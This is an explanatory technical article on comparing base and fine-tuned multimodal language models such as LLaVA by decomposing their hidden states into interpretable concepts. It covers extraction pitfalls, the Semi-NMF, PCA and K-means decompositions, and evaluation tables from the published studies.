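# Comparing base and fine-tuned multimodal models by the concepts in their hidden states

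## What is compared, and what "without retraining" means

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text. Developers often fine-tune a working model, which means training it further on a narrower dataset, such as medical scans or captions that mention places. The model before the fine-tuning under study is the base model, and the model after it is the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes the vectors the model computes internally as well as the answers it gives. To examine the internal change, a researcher can compare the two models by their concepts, which are components of these vectors that words and example pictures can describe. The researcher runs both models on the same images, records the vectors each one computes, breaks them into concepts, and checks which concepts the models share.

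A model is a "base" model only relative to the training that follows. LLaVA, an open multimodal model used in much of this research, has already been through earlier rounds of training, but it is the base model for any fine-tuning done on it next. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) use "base" for the text-only language model, before a visual encoder was attached. They study what changed when the model learned to use images. This differs from studying what a later, narrower fine-tuning changed, although many of the same tools apply.

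### From an image to the next word

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, describe a general layout with three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, or language backbone, processes the visual tokens along with any text and generates the output. In the LLaVA version they tested, the encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It divides the picture into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, so the connector passes 576 visual tokens to Vicuna-7B, a language model with 32 layers. Their main test model, DePALM, uses only 10 visual tokens for the whole picture. PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5, two of the newer families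 that Batra and colleagues study, have the same three parts but use other encoders and backbones.

Suppose the prompt asks for a description of a picture of a bus. The language model receives one sequence containing the visual tokens, then the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words), then any tokens it has already produced. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer updates the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The product is a score for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model chooses a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until it produces an end marker.

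The vector at position $p$ after a given layer is the hidden state, and the rule for updating it is an addition:

$$h^{p}_{(l+1)} = h^{p}_{(l)} + a^{p}_{(l)} + m^{p}_{(l)}$$

The term $a$ is the output of the attention block, which computes it from the hidden states at positions 1 to $p$. The term $m$ is the output of the MLP, a small feedforward network that works on $h + a$ at position $p$ alone. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention is the only way image content reaches a position where the model writes a word, and it allows the hidden state there to carry visual information even though no image data is input at that position. Because each layer adds to the running total, a hidden state from a deep layer reflects the work of all the layers before it. Parekh and colleagues give this as their reason for analysing $h$ rather than $a$ or $m$. For the models they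 study, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

### What fine-tuning leaves unconstrained

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them to make the target texts in a new dataset more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in Z} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the weights, $Z$ for the new dataset, $x$ for an input (in a multimodal model, an image with its prompt) and $y$ for the text the model should produce.

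Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common way to avoid this. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an addition to it, giving $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension $r$ is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update trains about 16.8 million parameters, while LoRA at rank 128 trains about one million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Subtracting $BA$ from the merged weights recovers $W_0$, so the merged weights and the LoRA matrices are enough to reconstruct both models for a comparison.

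Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) used this method in the central study of base and fine-tuned multimodal models, *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*. They fine-tuned LLaVA's language model at rank 128 on three subsets of Visual Genome, a collection of images with descriptions. The subsets contained about 21,000 samples that mentioned colours, 27,000 that mentioned places and 5,000 that mentioned sentiments.

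A low-rank update can have a large effect. The rank limits how many independent directions one matrix's contribution can change in, but not how far the output moves along them, and the changes from many layers accumulate in the residual stream. Parekh and colleagues typically describe a word's hidden states with 20 concepts, so changes in 128 directions per matrix could easily alter all 20.

The objective sums only over $Z$, so it doesn't keep the rest of the model from changing. If an update makes place-heavy captions more probable and also alters what the model computes for a bowl of fruit, the training loss reflects only the change in the captions. In *Model-Dowser*, Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026) describe the usual result, catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at tasks it handled before. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) illustrates one mechanism.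 Training the MLP blocks on a counting task improved counting, but the model also became more likely to produce number words when captioning ordinary images, and its accuracy on other tasks fell.

Test scores show some of this damage but explain little of it. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) tracks models through a sequence of seven image-understanding tasks. It reports that after the captioning task, Chameleon's score on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, dropped from 37.63 to 20.70. By the end of the sequence, the score had risen to 63.36, its highest point. A second model, JanusPro, also recovered on MMBench but fell from 24.92 to 15.72 on MMMU, a harder test. The paper suggests that captioning practice harmed JanusPro's ability to follow instructions. That seems plausible, but the scores can't show whether it is right, because a model gets the question wrong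 both when it has stopped representing what is in the picture and when it answers a multiple-choice question with a caption. A steady score is ambiguous too, since quite different hidden states can lead to the same top-ranked word.

### A concept as a direction

Interpreting hidden states requires units that a person can understand, and single coordinates rarely are. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed the concept activation vector as such a unit for image classifiers. The user chooses a concept by collecting examples of it, such as photographs of striped things, along with a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues record the network's activations for both sets at one layer and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction in activation space.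 In some experiments, 30 images were enough.

If $v$ is the unit vector in the "striped" direction and $h_k$ is the function that maps the layer's activations to the score for class $k$, then $\nabla h_k \cdot v$ is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in that direction. The share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive indicates how consistently stripes push the classifier towards "zebra". None of this changes the network, and Kim and colleagues listed working "without any retraining" among their aims.

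They also warned that a classifier trained on two arbitrary sets of images still yields a vector, even though that vector is meaningless. To guard against this, they repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from chance. The later methods have the same problem, because a procedure set to find 20 concepts will return 20 vectors whether or not each corresponds to anything the model uses.

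Later methods no longer required the user to choose the concepts. According to Parekh and colleagues, ACE automated concept extraction, and CRAFT found concepts by factorising the activations of image crops. Fel and colleagues then showed in 2023 that such methods are all variants of dictionary learning, which approximates many vectors as combinations of a few shared ones. This work all concerned image classifiers, and Parekh and colleagues extended it to multimodal models by decomposing the hidden states that belong to one word, such as "dog", across thousands of images. Because the resulting vectors are in the language model's own space, the unembedding matrix can translate them into words, which was not possible with earlier concept vectors for image classifiers. Khayatan and colleagues then applied the procedure to a model before and after fine-tuning.

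Automatic discovery is more useful for comparing models, because a user who must name concepts in advance can test whether "yellow" changed but will miss a change nobody thought to look for. But someone has to interpret the discovered vectors afterwards, and may see in them what they hope to find.

Every step in this line of work assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight direction and that the coefficient on that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Comparing two models also assumes that a change in a concept is a vector that one can add. Khayatan and colleagues offer modest evidence for linearity. They projected LLaVA's hidden states for the answers "yes" and "no" onto two dimensions at several depths and judged the two groups nearly separable by a line, at least in the last layers. But a line can separate two answers without every concept being a direction, and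 a quantity that the model represents around a circle would need at least two dimensions. Khayatan and colleagues also name linearity as a limitation and cite work that found non-linear features in language models. Linearity is best treated as a working assumption, more trustworthy in late layers than in early ones.

### Alteration, drift and bias

Given the weights of both models, the practical question is which of the base model's concepts fine-tuning kept, altered or removed, and which concepts in the fine-tuned model are new. "Removed" and "new" are relative to the dictionaries. A concept missing from a list of 20 may still exist in the model with too little weight to make the list, and Khayatan and colleagues are careful to write that some concepts disappear "to a certain extent".

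The answers support different kinds of claim, and it pays to keep them apart.

*Concept alteration* means that a concept's direction, describing words or example images differ between the base model and the fine-tuned model by more than the method's own noise. For example, a concept for "person" may acquire words for settings after training on captions about places, and developers often intend such changes.

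*Semantic drift* is the average movement of the whole set of concepts away from their base versions. It is most informative when measured at several points during training. Khayatan and colleagues observed that similarity to the original concepts kept falling as training went on. The average can mislead, because many small movements may add up to a large drift without any concept changing its meaning, and a small average may hide one concept that fine-tuning replaced outright.

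*Bias* is a judgement that a model links a concept to some attribute in a way that its intended use does not justify, as when a captioning model assigns a gender that the picture does not show. This judgement needs a standard from outside the model and evidence from the model's outputs, and the comparison provides neither. The comparison can also miss a bias that the base model already had, because if fine-tuning preserved the association, it will correctly show no change. Khayatan and colleagues speak of revealing "potential biases", and the word "potential" is necessary because the comparison alone cannot establish that a bias exists.

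### What the comparison requires

Khayatan and colleagues call their framework "training-free", which is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody updates the weights of either multimodal model to compare them. The researcher still has to fit a dictionary to the stored hidden states. The alternative method, which uses sparse autoencoders, trains separate small networks on those states, also without changing the multimodal models.

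"Without retraining" means reusing the results of fine-tuning that has already been done, so the method cannot show what fine-tuning would do in advance. Khayatan and colleagues summarise a change with concept shift vectors, which are averages of differences between the two models' hidden states, so someone must have run both models. Once those vectors exist, a user can add them to the base model's concepts without access to the fine-tuned model, which is perhaps why the method sounds like a substitute for training.

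Both models must also process the same images, and the researcher must be able to read their hidden states at a chosen layer. Describing the concepts in words also requires access to the unembedding matrix. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can have it for models with open weights. Outsiders who can reach a model only through an interface that returns text do not have it, even if they fine-tune the model through its provider, because they see neither set of hidden states. The two models also need a common architecture. Subtracting one hidden state from another makes sense only if their coordinates correspond, which is reasonable to expect when one model started from the other's weights but not when the two have separate origins.

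The analysis takes much less computation than training. Parekh and colleagues ran LLaVA on a single A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and needed about 90 minutes to extract hidden states from about 3,000 images, for one word in one model. With DePALM, which uses 10 visual tokens, the entire analysis of a word took 10 to 15 minutes on cheaper cards. Comparing two models doubles the extraction, so one word in LLaVA takes roughly three hours, but the base model's hidden states can be reused for every further fine-tuned version. The two models don't have to be in memory together, because a researcher can save the first model's hidden states to disk before loading the second. At 16 bits per number, 3,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers fill about 25 megabytes.

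## Collecting comparable hidden states from both models

A hidden state depends on the image, the prompt, the words already in the caption, the layer and the position. If any of these differs between the two models, the resulting difference in hidden states will look like an effect of fine-tuning. Collecting comparable states therefore mainly requires holding all five constant.

### Choosing the images

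Parekh and colleagues begin with one word, the token of interest. They keep an image only if that word occurs both in the caption the model generates and in a reference caption from the dataset. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the set of tokens the model generates for image $X_i$, and $y_i$ is the set of tokens in the reference caption, the image set for a token $t$ is

$$\mathbf{X}_t = \{X_i : t \in \hat{y}_i \cap y_i\}$$

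The model has to produce the word because the aim is to study how it represents words it uses. Parekh and colleagues also required the word to appear in the reference caption, to make the example pictures easier to interpret. This requirement removes images where the model mentions a bus but no annotator did, so if fine-tuning teaches a model to mention buses that aren't there, the comparison will miss it.

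Their images came from COCO, a captioning dataset with about 120,000 training images, each with five reference captions. They analysed eight words separately, including "dog", "bus" and "cake". Khayatan and colleagues also extracted hidden states from COCO images in their quantitative experiments, although they had fine-tuned on Visual Genome. With any dataset, it is worth checking whether the fine-tuned model was trained on any of the images.

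The filter matches words by spelling, regardless of meaning, so one of the 20 concepts that Parekh and colleagues found for "dog" was hot dogs. The example pictures make that easy to spot, but a word with two closely related senses could cause more trouble, especially if fine-tuning changes how often the model uses each sense.

### Choosing the position

Parekh and colleagues read the hidden state at the first position in the generated caption where the model outputs the token of interest. Later occurrences are less useful because the model can copy the word from its own text. Each image therefore gives one vector of length $D$, and the vectors from $M$ images form the columns of a $D \times M$ matrix $Z$.

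When extracting the hidden state for a word, it is easy to be off by one position. In the notation of Parekh and colleagues, the position that outputs a word receives the previous word as its input. If the caption begins "A red bus", the hidden state for "bus" is the vector at the position where "red" is the input and "bus" is the output. A script that finds "bus" in the finished caption and reads the vector at that index will get the state one position later, where "bus" is the input and the model predicts the next word. Either state can be a reasonable choice, depending on the question being studied. Anything bus-like in the earlier state must come from the image, the prompt or the preceding words, while the word "bus" itself also contributes to the later state.

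Tokenisation complicates this further. In a question on the Hugging Face developer forum, *[LLaVA-1.5] Validating Logic for Token-Level KV Cache Extraction*, a developer gives the example of "umbrella", which splits into three pieces, and proposes to rebuild the word and read the state at its last piece. For comparing visual content, the position that outputs the first piece is probably better, because once "um" and "bre" are in the text, the model can finish the word from its spelling. The developer also mentions that images shift token positions. In LLaVA-1.5, one image placeholder in the prompt becomes 576 visual tokens, so every later position moves by 575 unless the software has already expanded the placeholder.

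### Pairing the states

Khayatan and colleagues run this extraction on both models. The base model gives a matrix $A$ with $M^a$ columns, and the fine-tuned model gives a matrix $B$ with $M^b$ columns. An image $x_m$ that appears in both sets has two hidden states, $a_m$ from the base model and $b_m$ from the fine-tuned model, and the change between them is $b_m - a_m$. Without this pairing, a researcher could compare the two sets of vectors only as wholes and could not tell which differences came from the models and which from the images.

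The two sets usually differ in size because each depends on what its own model generated. Suppose 1,000 images have "bus" in a reference caption. The base model outputs "bus" for 900 of them and the fine-tuned model for 700, with 650 in common. Then 250 images have a state only from the base model, 50 have one only from the fine-tuned model, and 50 have one from neither. The difference $b_m - a_m$ can be computed only for the 650. For the 250, fine-tuning changed the model's choice of words, perhaps from "bus" to "station", and these images may well contain the strongest examples of the change under study. An average over the 650 excludes them and will tend to underestimate the effect of fine-tuning.

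The missing images can also distort the concepts. If the researcher fits each dictionary to its own model's full set, the base dictionary will reflect 250 images that the fine-tuned set lacks. A concept for buses in heavy traffic might then seem to disappear only because the images showing it are missing from the second set. Fitting both dictionaries to the 650 shared images prevents this, but limits the study to cases where the models agree on the word. If the researcher publishes all four counts, readers can at least judge how much the filter removed.

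### When the two captions differ

Even for the shared images, the comparison is confounded by the words each model writes before the word being compared. For the same picture, the base model might write "A red bus parked on the street" while a model fine-tuned on captions about places writes "A city street with a bus". "Bus" follows "A red" in the first caption and "A city street with a" in the second, and attention lets the hidden state draw on all of those preceding words. If $b_m$ is more strongly related to streets than $a_m$, the reason may be that the fine-tuned model represents buses differently, or that it has just written "street".

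*Token Activation mAP to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes the same difficulty within a single model, where earlier tokens add activations that interfere with explanations of later ones. Averaging over many images doesn't remove the problem when comparing two models, because fine-tuning on place captions shifts the wording in the same direction across images, so the context differences don't cancel out.

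The size of the effect is measurable, however. Write $a(x, c)$ and $b(x, c)$ for the two models' hidden states when the image is $x$ and the words before "bus" are $c$. Let $c^a$ be the words the base model wrote and $c^b$ the words the fine-tuned model wrote. Then

$$b(x,c^b) - a(x,c^a) = \underbrace{b(x,c^a) - a(x,c^a)}_{\text{change of model}} + \underbrace{b(x,c^b) - b(x,c^a)}_{\text{change of context}}$$

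The only new quantity is $b(x, c^a)$, the fine-tuned model's hidden state when it reads the base model's caption. Computing it takes one forward pass per image and no text generation. The split could also go through $a(x, c^b)$, the base model's hidden state when it reads the fine-tuned model's caption. The two splits may differ because the models may respond differently to the same words, so it is safer to compute both. Both states in the difference $a(x, c^b) - a(x, c^a)$ come from the base model, so it reflects only the change in caption. If it is nearly as large as the total difference, most of the apparent change in representation comes from the change in wording.

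Feeding both models the same fixed caption keeps only the "change of model" term. The caption can be the base model's, the fine-tuned model's, a reference caption or a short neutral phrase such as "A photo of a". Using a fixed caption also solves the problem of missing images, because each model then has a state for every image, even if it would not have written "bus" itself.

This has two drawbacks. First, at least one model has to process text it would not have written. If the base model wrote the caption, this affects only the fine-tuned model, so a reference caption treats the two more evenly. Second, a detailed caption leaks information, since a model given "A red double-decker" can represent redness without using the picture. Rerunning the caption with a noise image would show how much comes from the text alone. Parekh and colleagues similarly used noise images as a baseline for their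 whole extraction procedure.

Any fixed caption also removes differences in what the models choose to write. Fine-tuning may have taught the model exactly such a difference, such as writing about the street before the bus. A fixed caption measures how the models differ when they read the same text. States from freely written captions describe the models as they actually run, but combine that difference with the effect of the captions themselves being different. For a claim about representations, the fixed caption is the better main analysis, with the free captions reported beside it. At the position just before "bus", the researcher should also save the probability each model gives to "bus", because a model about to write "truck" is in a different state from one about to write "bus".

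The definitions in the published study suggest free captions, since Khayatan and colleagues build each image set from the model's own response and take $b_m - a_m$ over the images that the two sets share. The separate sizes $M^a$ and $M^b$ make sense only if the sets differ, although one sentence in their description could suggest that every sample has the word in both responses. The definitions don't hold the caption constant, so the shift vectors probably contain some effect of context, though how much is unknown. But the equations don't rule out a second pass over a common caption. Anyone reproducing the numbers would need to check which method was used in xl-vlms, the public code repository for both this study and that of Parekh and colleagues.

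### Choosing the layer

Parekh and colleagues used layer 31 of a 32-layer language model, which they describe as the final layer before the unembedding matrix. They repeated the analysis at every layer for "dog" and "cat", scoring how well each concept's words matched its pictures. The words matched no better than random ones in the early layers, but the match improved noticeably between about layer 20 and layer 25. Khayatan and colleagues also found that their shift vectors worked better in deeper layers.

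These results favour late layers, but they don't show that early layers lack visual content. The model applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer, so an earlier layer could hold the same information in a form that the matrix can't translate into words.

In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to recover properties of objects in synthetic scenes from the internal vectors of eight models, at the middle and last layers. As a control, they trained the same kind of classifier on shuffled labels. The classifiers recovered colour at both layers in all eight models. Material, number and shape were harder to recover, and the last-layer results for these were best in Qwen2-VL, MiniCPM-o and InternVL. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the margin over the control was small, though statistically significant in most cases. The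 classifiers read an average over all the input tokens, so these results can't show what the hidden state for a single word contains. But they make it risky to assume that a middle layer is empty just because its concepts decode into nonsense.

Late layers also have a drawback, because hidden states just before the output determine which word is likely to come next. Much of any difference between the models there may therefore reflect word choice. A shift towards "station" could mean that the fine-tuned model represents the setting differently, or only that it is more likely to write "station" next.

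For questions about visual content, a researcher can also collect states at the visual token positions, and Parekh and colleagues report that their method works there too. In a model where each token attends only to earlier tokens, the caption can't affect these states because it comes after the image. This removes the caption confound as long as both models receive the same text, if any, before the image. These states aren't tied to a particular word, so the researcher has to select images another way, such as by the reference captions alone.

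Saving several layers takes little storage if the token position is fixed in advance. One vector from each of 32 layers, for 3,000 images, takes about 0.8 GB at 16 bits per number. Saving every position for the same images would take about 15 GB for a single layer, because LLaVA has roughly 620 tokens per image.

### Extraction software

The standard technique is a forward hook, a function that copies a layer's output while the model runs. VLM-Lens, the toolkit that Sheta and colleagues introduced with their experiments, wraps hooks in a common interface. The user writes a configuration file that names the model, the images, the prompt and the layers, and the toolkit stores the resulting vectors in a database. To compare two models, the user can write two configuration files that differ only in the model path and the output database name.

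Sheta and colleagues list 16 supported models: Aya-Vision, BLIP-2, CLIP, CogVLM, GLaMM, InternLM-XComposer, InternVL, Janus, LLaVA, MiniCPM-o, MiniCPM-V-2, Molmo, PaliGemma, Pixtral, PerceptionLM and Qwen2-VL. But compling-wat's *vlm-competence-dev Documentation*, a guide to the same toolkit, marks CogVLM as pending. Adding a model means writing a new class for it, without changing the core code.

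VLM-Lens runs one forward pass over an image and a prompt, which suits the fixed-caption procedure because the caption can go into the prompt. For freely written captions, the user has to generate the text first and then feed it back. The database has fields for the image path, prompt and layer name but none for the token position, so the user must record that separately.

In their classifier experiments, Sheta and colleagues read the output of the normalisation module that follows attention. In a backbone like LLaVA's, this is a rescaled version of $h + a$, before the MLP has added its output. Collecting the hidden state $h$ requires hooking the whole layer instead.

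LLaVA-1.5 used 29 GB of memory and took about 26 minutes to process 2,690 images on one A40 graphics processor. That time includes the forward passes and saving the results to the database, but not loading the model. Sheta and colleagues ran some models in float32 and others in float16 or bfloat16. The two models in a comparison should use the same format. Rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4% in bfloat16 and 0.05% in float16, and that difference could hide a small shift between the models' hidden states.

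vLLM, an engine for running language models quickly, can also save hidden states from chosen layers. By default it saves them only for the prompt, and the user has to switch on an option to include generated tokens. It stores the token identifiers in the same file, as vLLM's documentation shows, which makes it easier to find the right position. The example there uses a text prompt, so a user with a multimodal model should first check how the visual tokens are counted. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* promotes a rival tool, DMI, that captures more kinds of internal values, but its comparison with vLLM used Qwen3-4B, a text-only model.

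### What to record

- The exact weights of both models, the rank and merging of any LoRA update, the number format and the software versions.
- The image identifiers and reference captions, with the four counts of images on which both models, only one, or neither produced the word.
- The full prompt, including its template, and the image preprocessing.
- Every caption, with its token identifiers, and whether each model wrote its own or read a fixed one. For generated captions, also the decoding settings. Always choosing the most probable token avoids random differences between runs.
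- The rule for the position: which occurrence, which piece of a split word, and whether the position outputs the word or receives it.
- The layer's name in the code and whether the count starts at zero. Some libraries return the input embeddings as entry 0, which moves every layer by one.
- The result of running the base model against itself through the whole pipeline. With identical inputs and settings, $b_m - a_m$ should be zero or close to it, and anything larger points to a fault in the extraction.

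## Turning hidden states into concepts with words and images

Extraction leaves one matrix of hidden states per model, with a column for each image. For "dog", Parekh and colleagues had 3,693 training images, so their matrix $Z$ had 4,096 rows and 3,693 columns, or about 15 million numbers. To make this readable, they approximated every column as a mixture of a few shared vectors:

$$Z \approx UV, \qquad z_m \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{km}\, u_k$$

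Each of the $K$ columns of $U$ is a concept, and together they form the dictionary. The entry $v_{km}$ of $V$, called the concept activation, measures how much of concept $k$ the hidden state for image $m$ contains. With $K = 20$, $U$ and $V$ hold about 156,000 numbers, roughly 1% of what $Z$ holds. Twenty vectors are too few to describe 3,693 images individually, so a good fit has to rely on properties that many images share, such as a colour or a setting.

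### PCA, K-means and Semi-NMF

The equation alone doesn't determine the concepts. For any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $R$, the pair $UR$ and $R^{-1}V$ has the same product as $U$ and $V$ but contains different concepts. Each decomposition method narrows the choice with its own constraint.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be orthogonal, $U^\top U = I$. The activations can be negative, so the description of a picture may include a negative amount of "brown", which is hard to interpret. Orthogonality also prevents PCA from returning both of two related properties, such as "small" and "young", if the model represents them by directions less than a right angle apart.

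K-means requires each column of $V$ to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it sorts the images into $K$ groups. Each concept is the average hidden state of its group. An image of a black dog with long hair can go into only one group, even if "black" and "long hair" are separate groups.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of $U$ and $V$ to be zero or positive. It has a reputation for the most interpretable results, since concepts can only add to a description. But hidden states contain negative numbers, which NMF can't reproduce because a sum of products of non-negative numbers is never negative.

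Parekh and colleagues therefore used Semi-NMF, which keeps the constraint on $V$ and lets $U$ take any sign. They also added a penalty that favours using few concepts per image:

$$U^*, V^* = \arg\min_{U,V} \; \|Z - UV\|_F^2 + \lambda \|V\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } V \ge 0,\; \|u_k\|_2 \le 1 \text{ for all } k$$

The first term is the total squared error of the approximation. The second is the sum of all activations, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that Parekh and colleagues set to 1. Without the limit on the length of each $u_k$, this penalty would have no effect, because doubling every concept and halving every activation leaves $UV$ unchanged but halves the second term.

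K-means and Semi-NMF both start from an initial guess, and different guesses can produce different dictionaries. Before comparing two models, it makes sense to fit the base model's dictionary several times and see which concepts recur. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library that includes all of these decompositions and a stability metric. The library is built for text-only language models, so users would have to adapt it for a multimodal model. Parekh and colleagues used the general-purpose library scikit-learn.

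### Describing a new image

Once the dictionary exists, a researcher can describe an image that played no part in fitting it. The researcher extracts the image's hidden state $z$ in the usual way and holds $U$ fixed while solving for the activations:

$$v(x) = \arg\min_{v \ge 0} \; \|z - Uv\|_2^2 + \lambda \|v\|_1$$

This is the Semi-NMF version. K-means assigns $z$ to the nearest concept, and PCA takes the inner product of each concept with $z$, usually after subtracting the average hidden state from $z$.

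If the concepts are orthogonal and have length 1, the solution is $v_k = \max(0,\, u_k^\top z - \lambda/2)$, so the penalty reduces strong matches by $\lambda/2$ and sets weak matches to 0. Suppose a hidden state has inner products of 6 with "black", 2 with "long hair" and 0.3 with "hot dog". With $\lambda = 1$, the activations are 5.5, 1.5 and 0. Real Semi-NMF concepts aren't orthogonal, so more than one can account for the same part of $z$, and their activations have to be computed together with an iterative solver.

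The formula also shows that the same $\lambda$ can have different effects in different models. If fine-tuning doubled the length of every hidden state, the same $\lambda$ would remove fewer concepts, and the fine-tuned model would appear to use more concepts per image. Comparing the average length of the two models' hidden states first would reveal this.

A mixture can describe an image with several concepts, whereas K-means would assign it only one. For a picture of a dog in Parekh and colleagues' test set, the three strongest concepts were long hair, small or puppy-like dogs, and black-and-white colouring.

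### From a vector to a label

A concept is still a list of 4,096 numbers at this point. Parekh and colleagues attach pictures and words to it.

The pictures for each concept, called its image grounding, come from $V$. Row $k$ contains the activation of concept $k$ for every training image, and Parekh and colleagues keep the five images with the largest absolute values. Taking absolute values makes no difference for Semi-NMF, because its activations are never negative. For PCA, an image with an activation of −8 ranks above one with +5, so the pictures may show the opposite of what the concept's words describe. For K-means, every image in a group has an activation of 1, so choosing five requires another rule, such as closeness to the group's average.

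The words, or text grounding, come from the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product $W_U u_k$ contains a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Parekh and colleagues take the 15 highest-scoring entries and discard any that aren't English, are stop words such as "the", or have fewer than three characters.

One "dog" concept, labelled "black dog", is a column of $U$ fitted together with 19 others. Sorting its row of $V$ brings up photographs of black dogs. Multiplying the column by $W_U$ gives about 50,000 scores. The top 15 entries might include "black" with and without a capital letter, "dark", "a" and a comma, and the filter removes the last two. In an overview diagram of the method, the remaining words for such a concept are "black", "large" and "dark". A person then looks at the pictures and words, decides that colour matters more than size, and writes the label "black dog".

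To test such labels, Parekh and colleagues annotated 160 test images of "dog" by hand for four properties. For each matching concept, they counted how many of the images with activations above half of the concept's maximum had the property. The share was 100% for hot dogs, 93.3% for black dogs, 76% for brown or orange dogs and 50% for bulldogs. The bulldog concept also responded to toy dogs, which had already appeared among its five example pictures. The brown-dog concept sometimes responded to dark dogs, which neither its pictures nor its words had suggested.

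This is the study's most direct check of labels, but it is small. It covers only properties already known to have a matching concept, so the other 16 concepts may have less reliable labels. The percentages also don't show how many black dogs failed to activate the "black dog" concept.

LLaVA allows another check, because its 576 visual tokens correspond to patches of the picture. The inner product of a concept with each visual token's hidden state at the same layer gives a rough map of where the concept is present. If the map for a concept labeled "black dog" has high values over a black sofa, the label is wrong.

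### Tests on unseen images

Parekh and colleagues ran their main experiments on DePALM, trained to caption COCO images. Its CLIP encoder and its language backbone, OPT-6.7B, were frozen, so training had changed only the connector. For each of eight words, the researchers fitted 20 concepts at layer 31. Each word had between 837 ("baby") and 3,693 ("dog") training images, and between 44 and 167 test images.

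For each test image, they found the most active concept and measured how well its words fitted the picture. Their main measure was CLIPScore, which uses a CLIP network to compare the picture with a comma-separated list of up to ten words. They compared the decompositions with several baselines. "Random words" replaces each concept's words with arbitrary English ones. "Noise images" runs the whole procedure on random pixels. "Simple" skips decomposition and uses the longest hidden states in $Z$ as the dictionary. Human-written captions for the images give a practical upper limit. The last row of the table averages over 30 more object words.

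| Word | Random words | Noise images | Simple | PCA | K-means | Semi-NMF | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.425 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.599 | 0.610 | 0.783 |
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.425 | 0.667 | 0.509 | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.736 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.410 | 0.642 | 0.554 | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.727 |
| Cat | 0.539 | 0.461 | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.798 |
| Baby | 0.532 | 0.471 | 0.631 | 0.575 | 0.636 | 0.621 | 0.811 |
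| Car | 0.518 | 0.461 | 0.605 | 0.547 | 0.602 | 0.614 | 0.766 |
| Cake | 0.488 | 0.473 | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.772 |
| Bear | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.651 | 0.564 | 0.680 | 0.660 | 0.798 |
| 30 others | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.763 |

Semi-NMF beat random words, noise images and PCA on all eight words by statistically significant margins, so the words carry information about the pictures. But on the 30 extra words, Semi-NMF closed a little less than half the gap between random words and human captions.

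In the table, K-means scored higher than Semi-NMF on five of the eight words and on the average of the 30 others. The difference was significant for only two words, "cat", where Semi-NMF scored higher, and "cake", where K-means did. The table therefore doesn't show that Semi-NMF describes images better than K-means, although the test puts Semi-NMF at a disadvantage by scoring one concept per image and ignoring the rest of the mixture.

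The Simple baseline came within 0.005 of Semi-NMF on the 30 extra words, even though it doesn't find any concepts. A hidden state from the position that outputs "dog" tends to decode into dog-related words, which fit any photograph of a dog. A high CLIPScore can therefore mean that the words fit dogs in general but describe little about the particular dog. Scoring each concept's words against other dog pictures as well would show whether they fit the particular dog better than dogs in general.

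Parekh and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B write phrases from each concept's words, then used BERTScore to measure how similar these were to the human captions. Semi-NMF did best on "dog", "bus", "cat" and "bear", but on "car" it scored 0.379 against 0.448 for Simple. The two measures differ even on the baselines, with noise images beating random words for all eight words on BERTScore but for none on CLIPScore.

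### Overlap and grounding quality

The case for Semi-NMF rests on how distinct its concepts are. For every pair of concepts in a dictionary, Parekh and colleagues computed the fraction of words they share, and then averaged:

$$\text{Overlap}(U) = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k} \sum_{l \ne k} \frac{|T_l \cap T_k|}{|T_k|}$$

$T_k$ is the set of words for concept $k$. A value of 0.5 means that two concepts from the same dictionary share half their words on average.

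| Word | PCA | Semi-NMF | K-means | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.004 | 0.086 | 0.501 | 0.371 |
| Bus | 0.002 | 0.177 | 0.487 | 0.622 |
| Train | 0.015 | 0.107 | 0.367 | 0.619 |
| Cat | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| Baby | 0.006 | 0.187 | 0.502 | 0.645 |
| Car | 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.322 | 0.246 |
| Cake | 0.005 | 0.147 | 0.398 | 0.415 |
| Bear | 0.002 | 0.203 | 0.360 | 0.556 |
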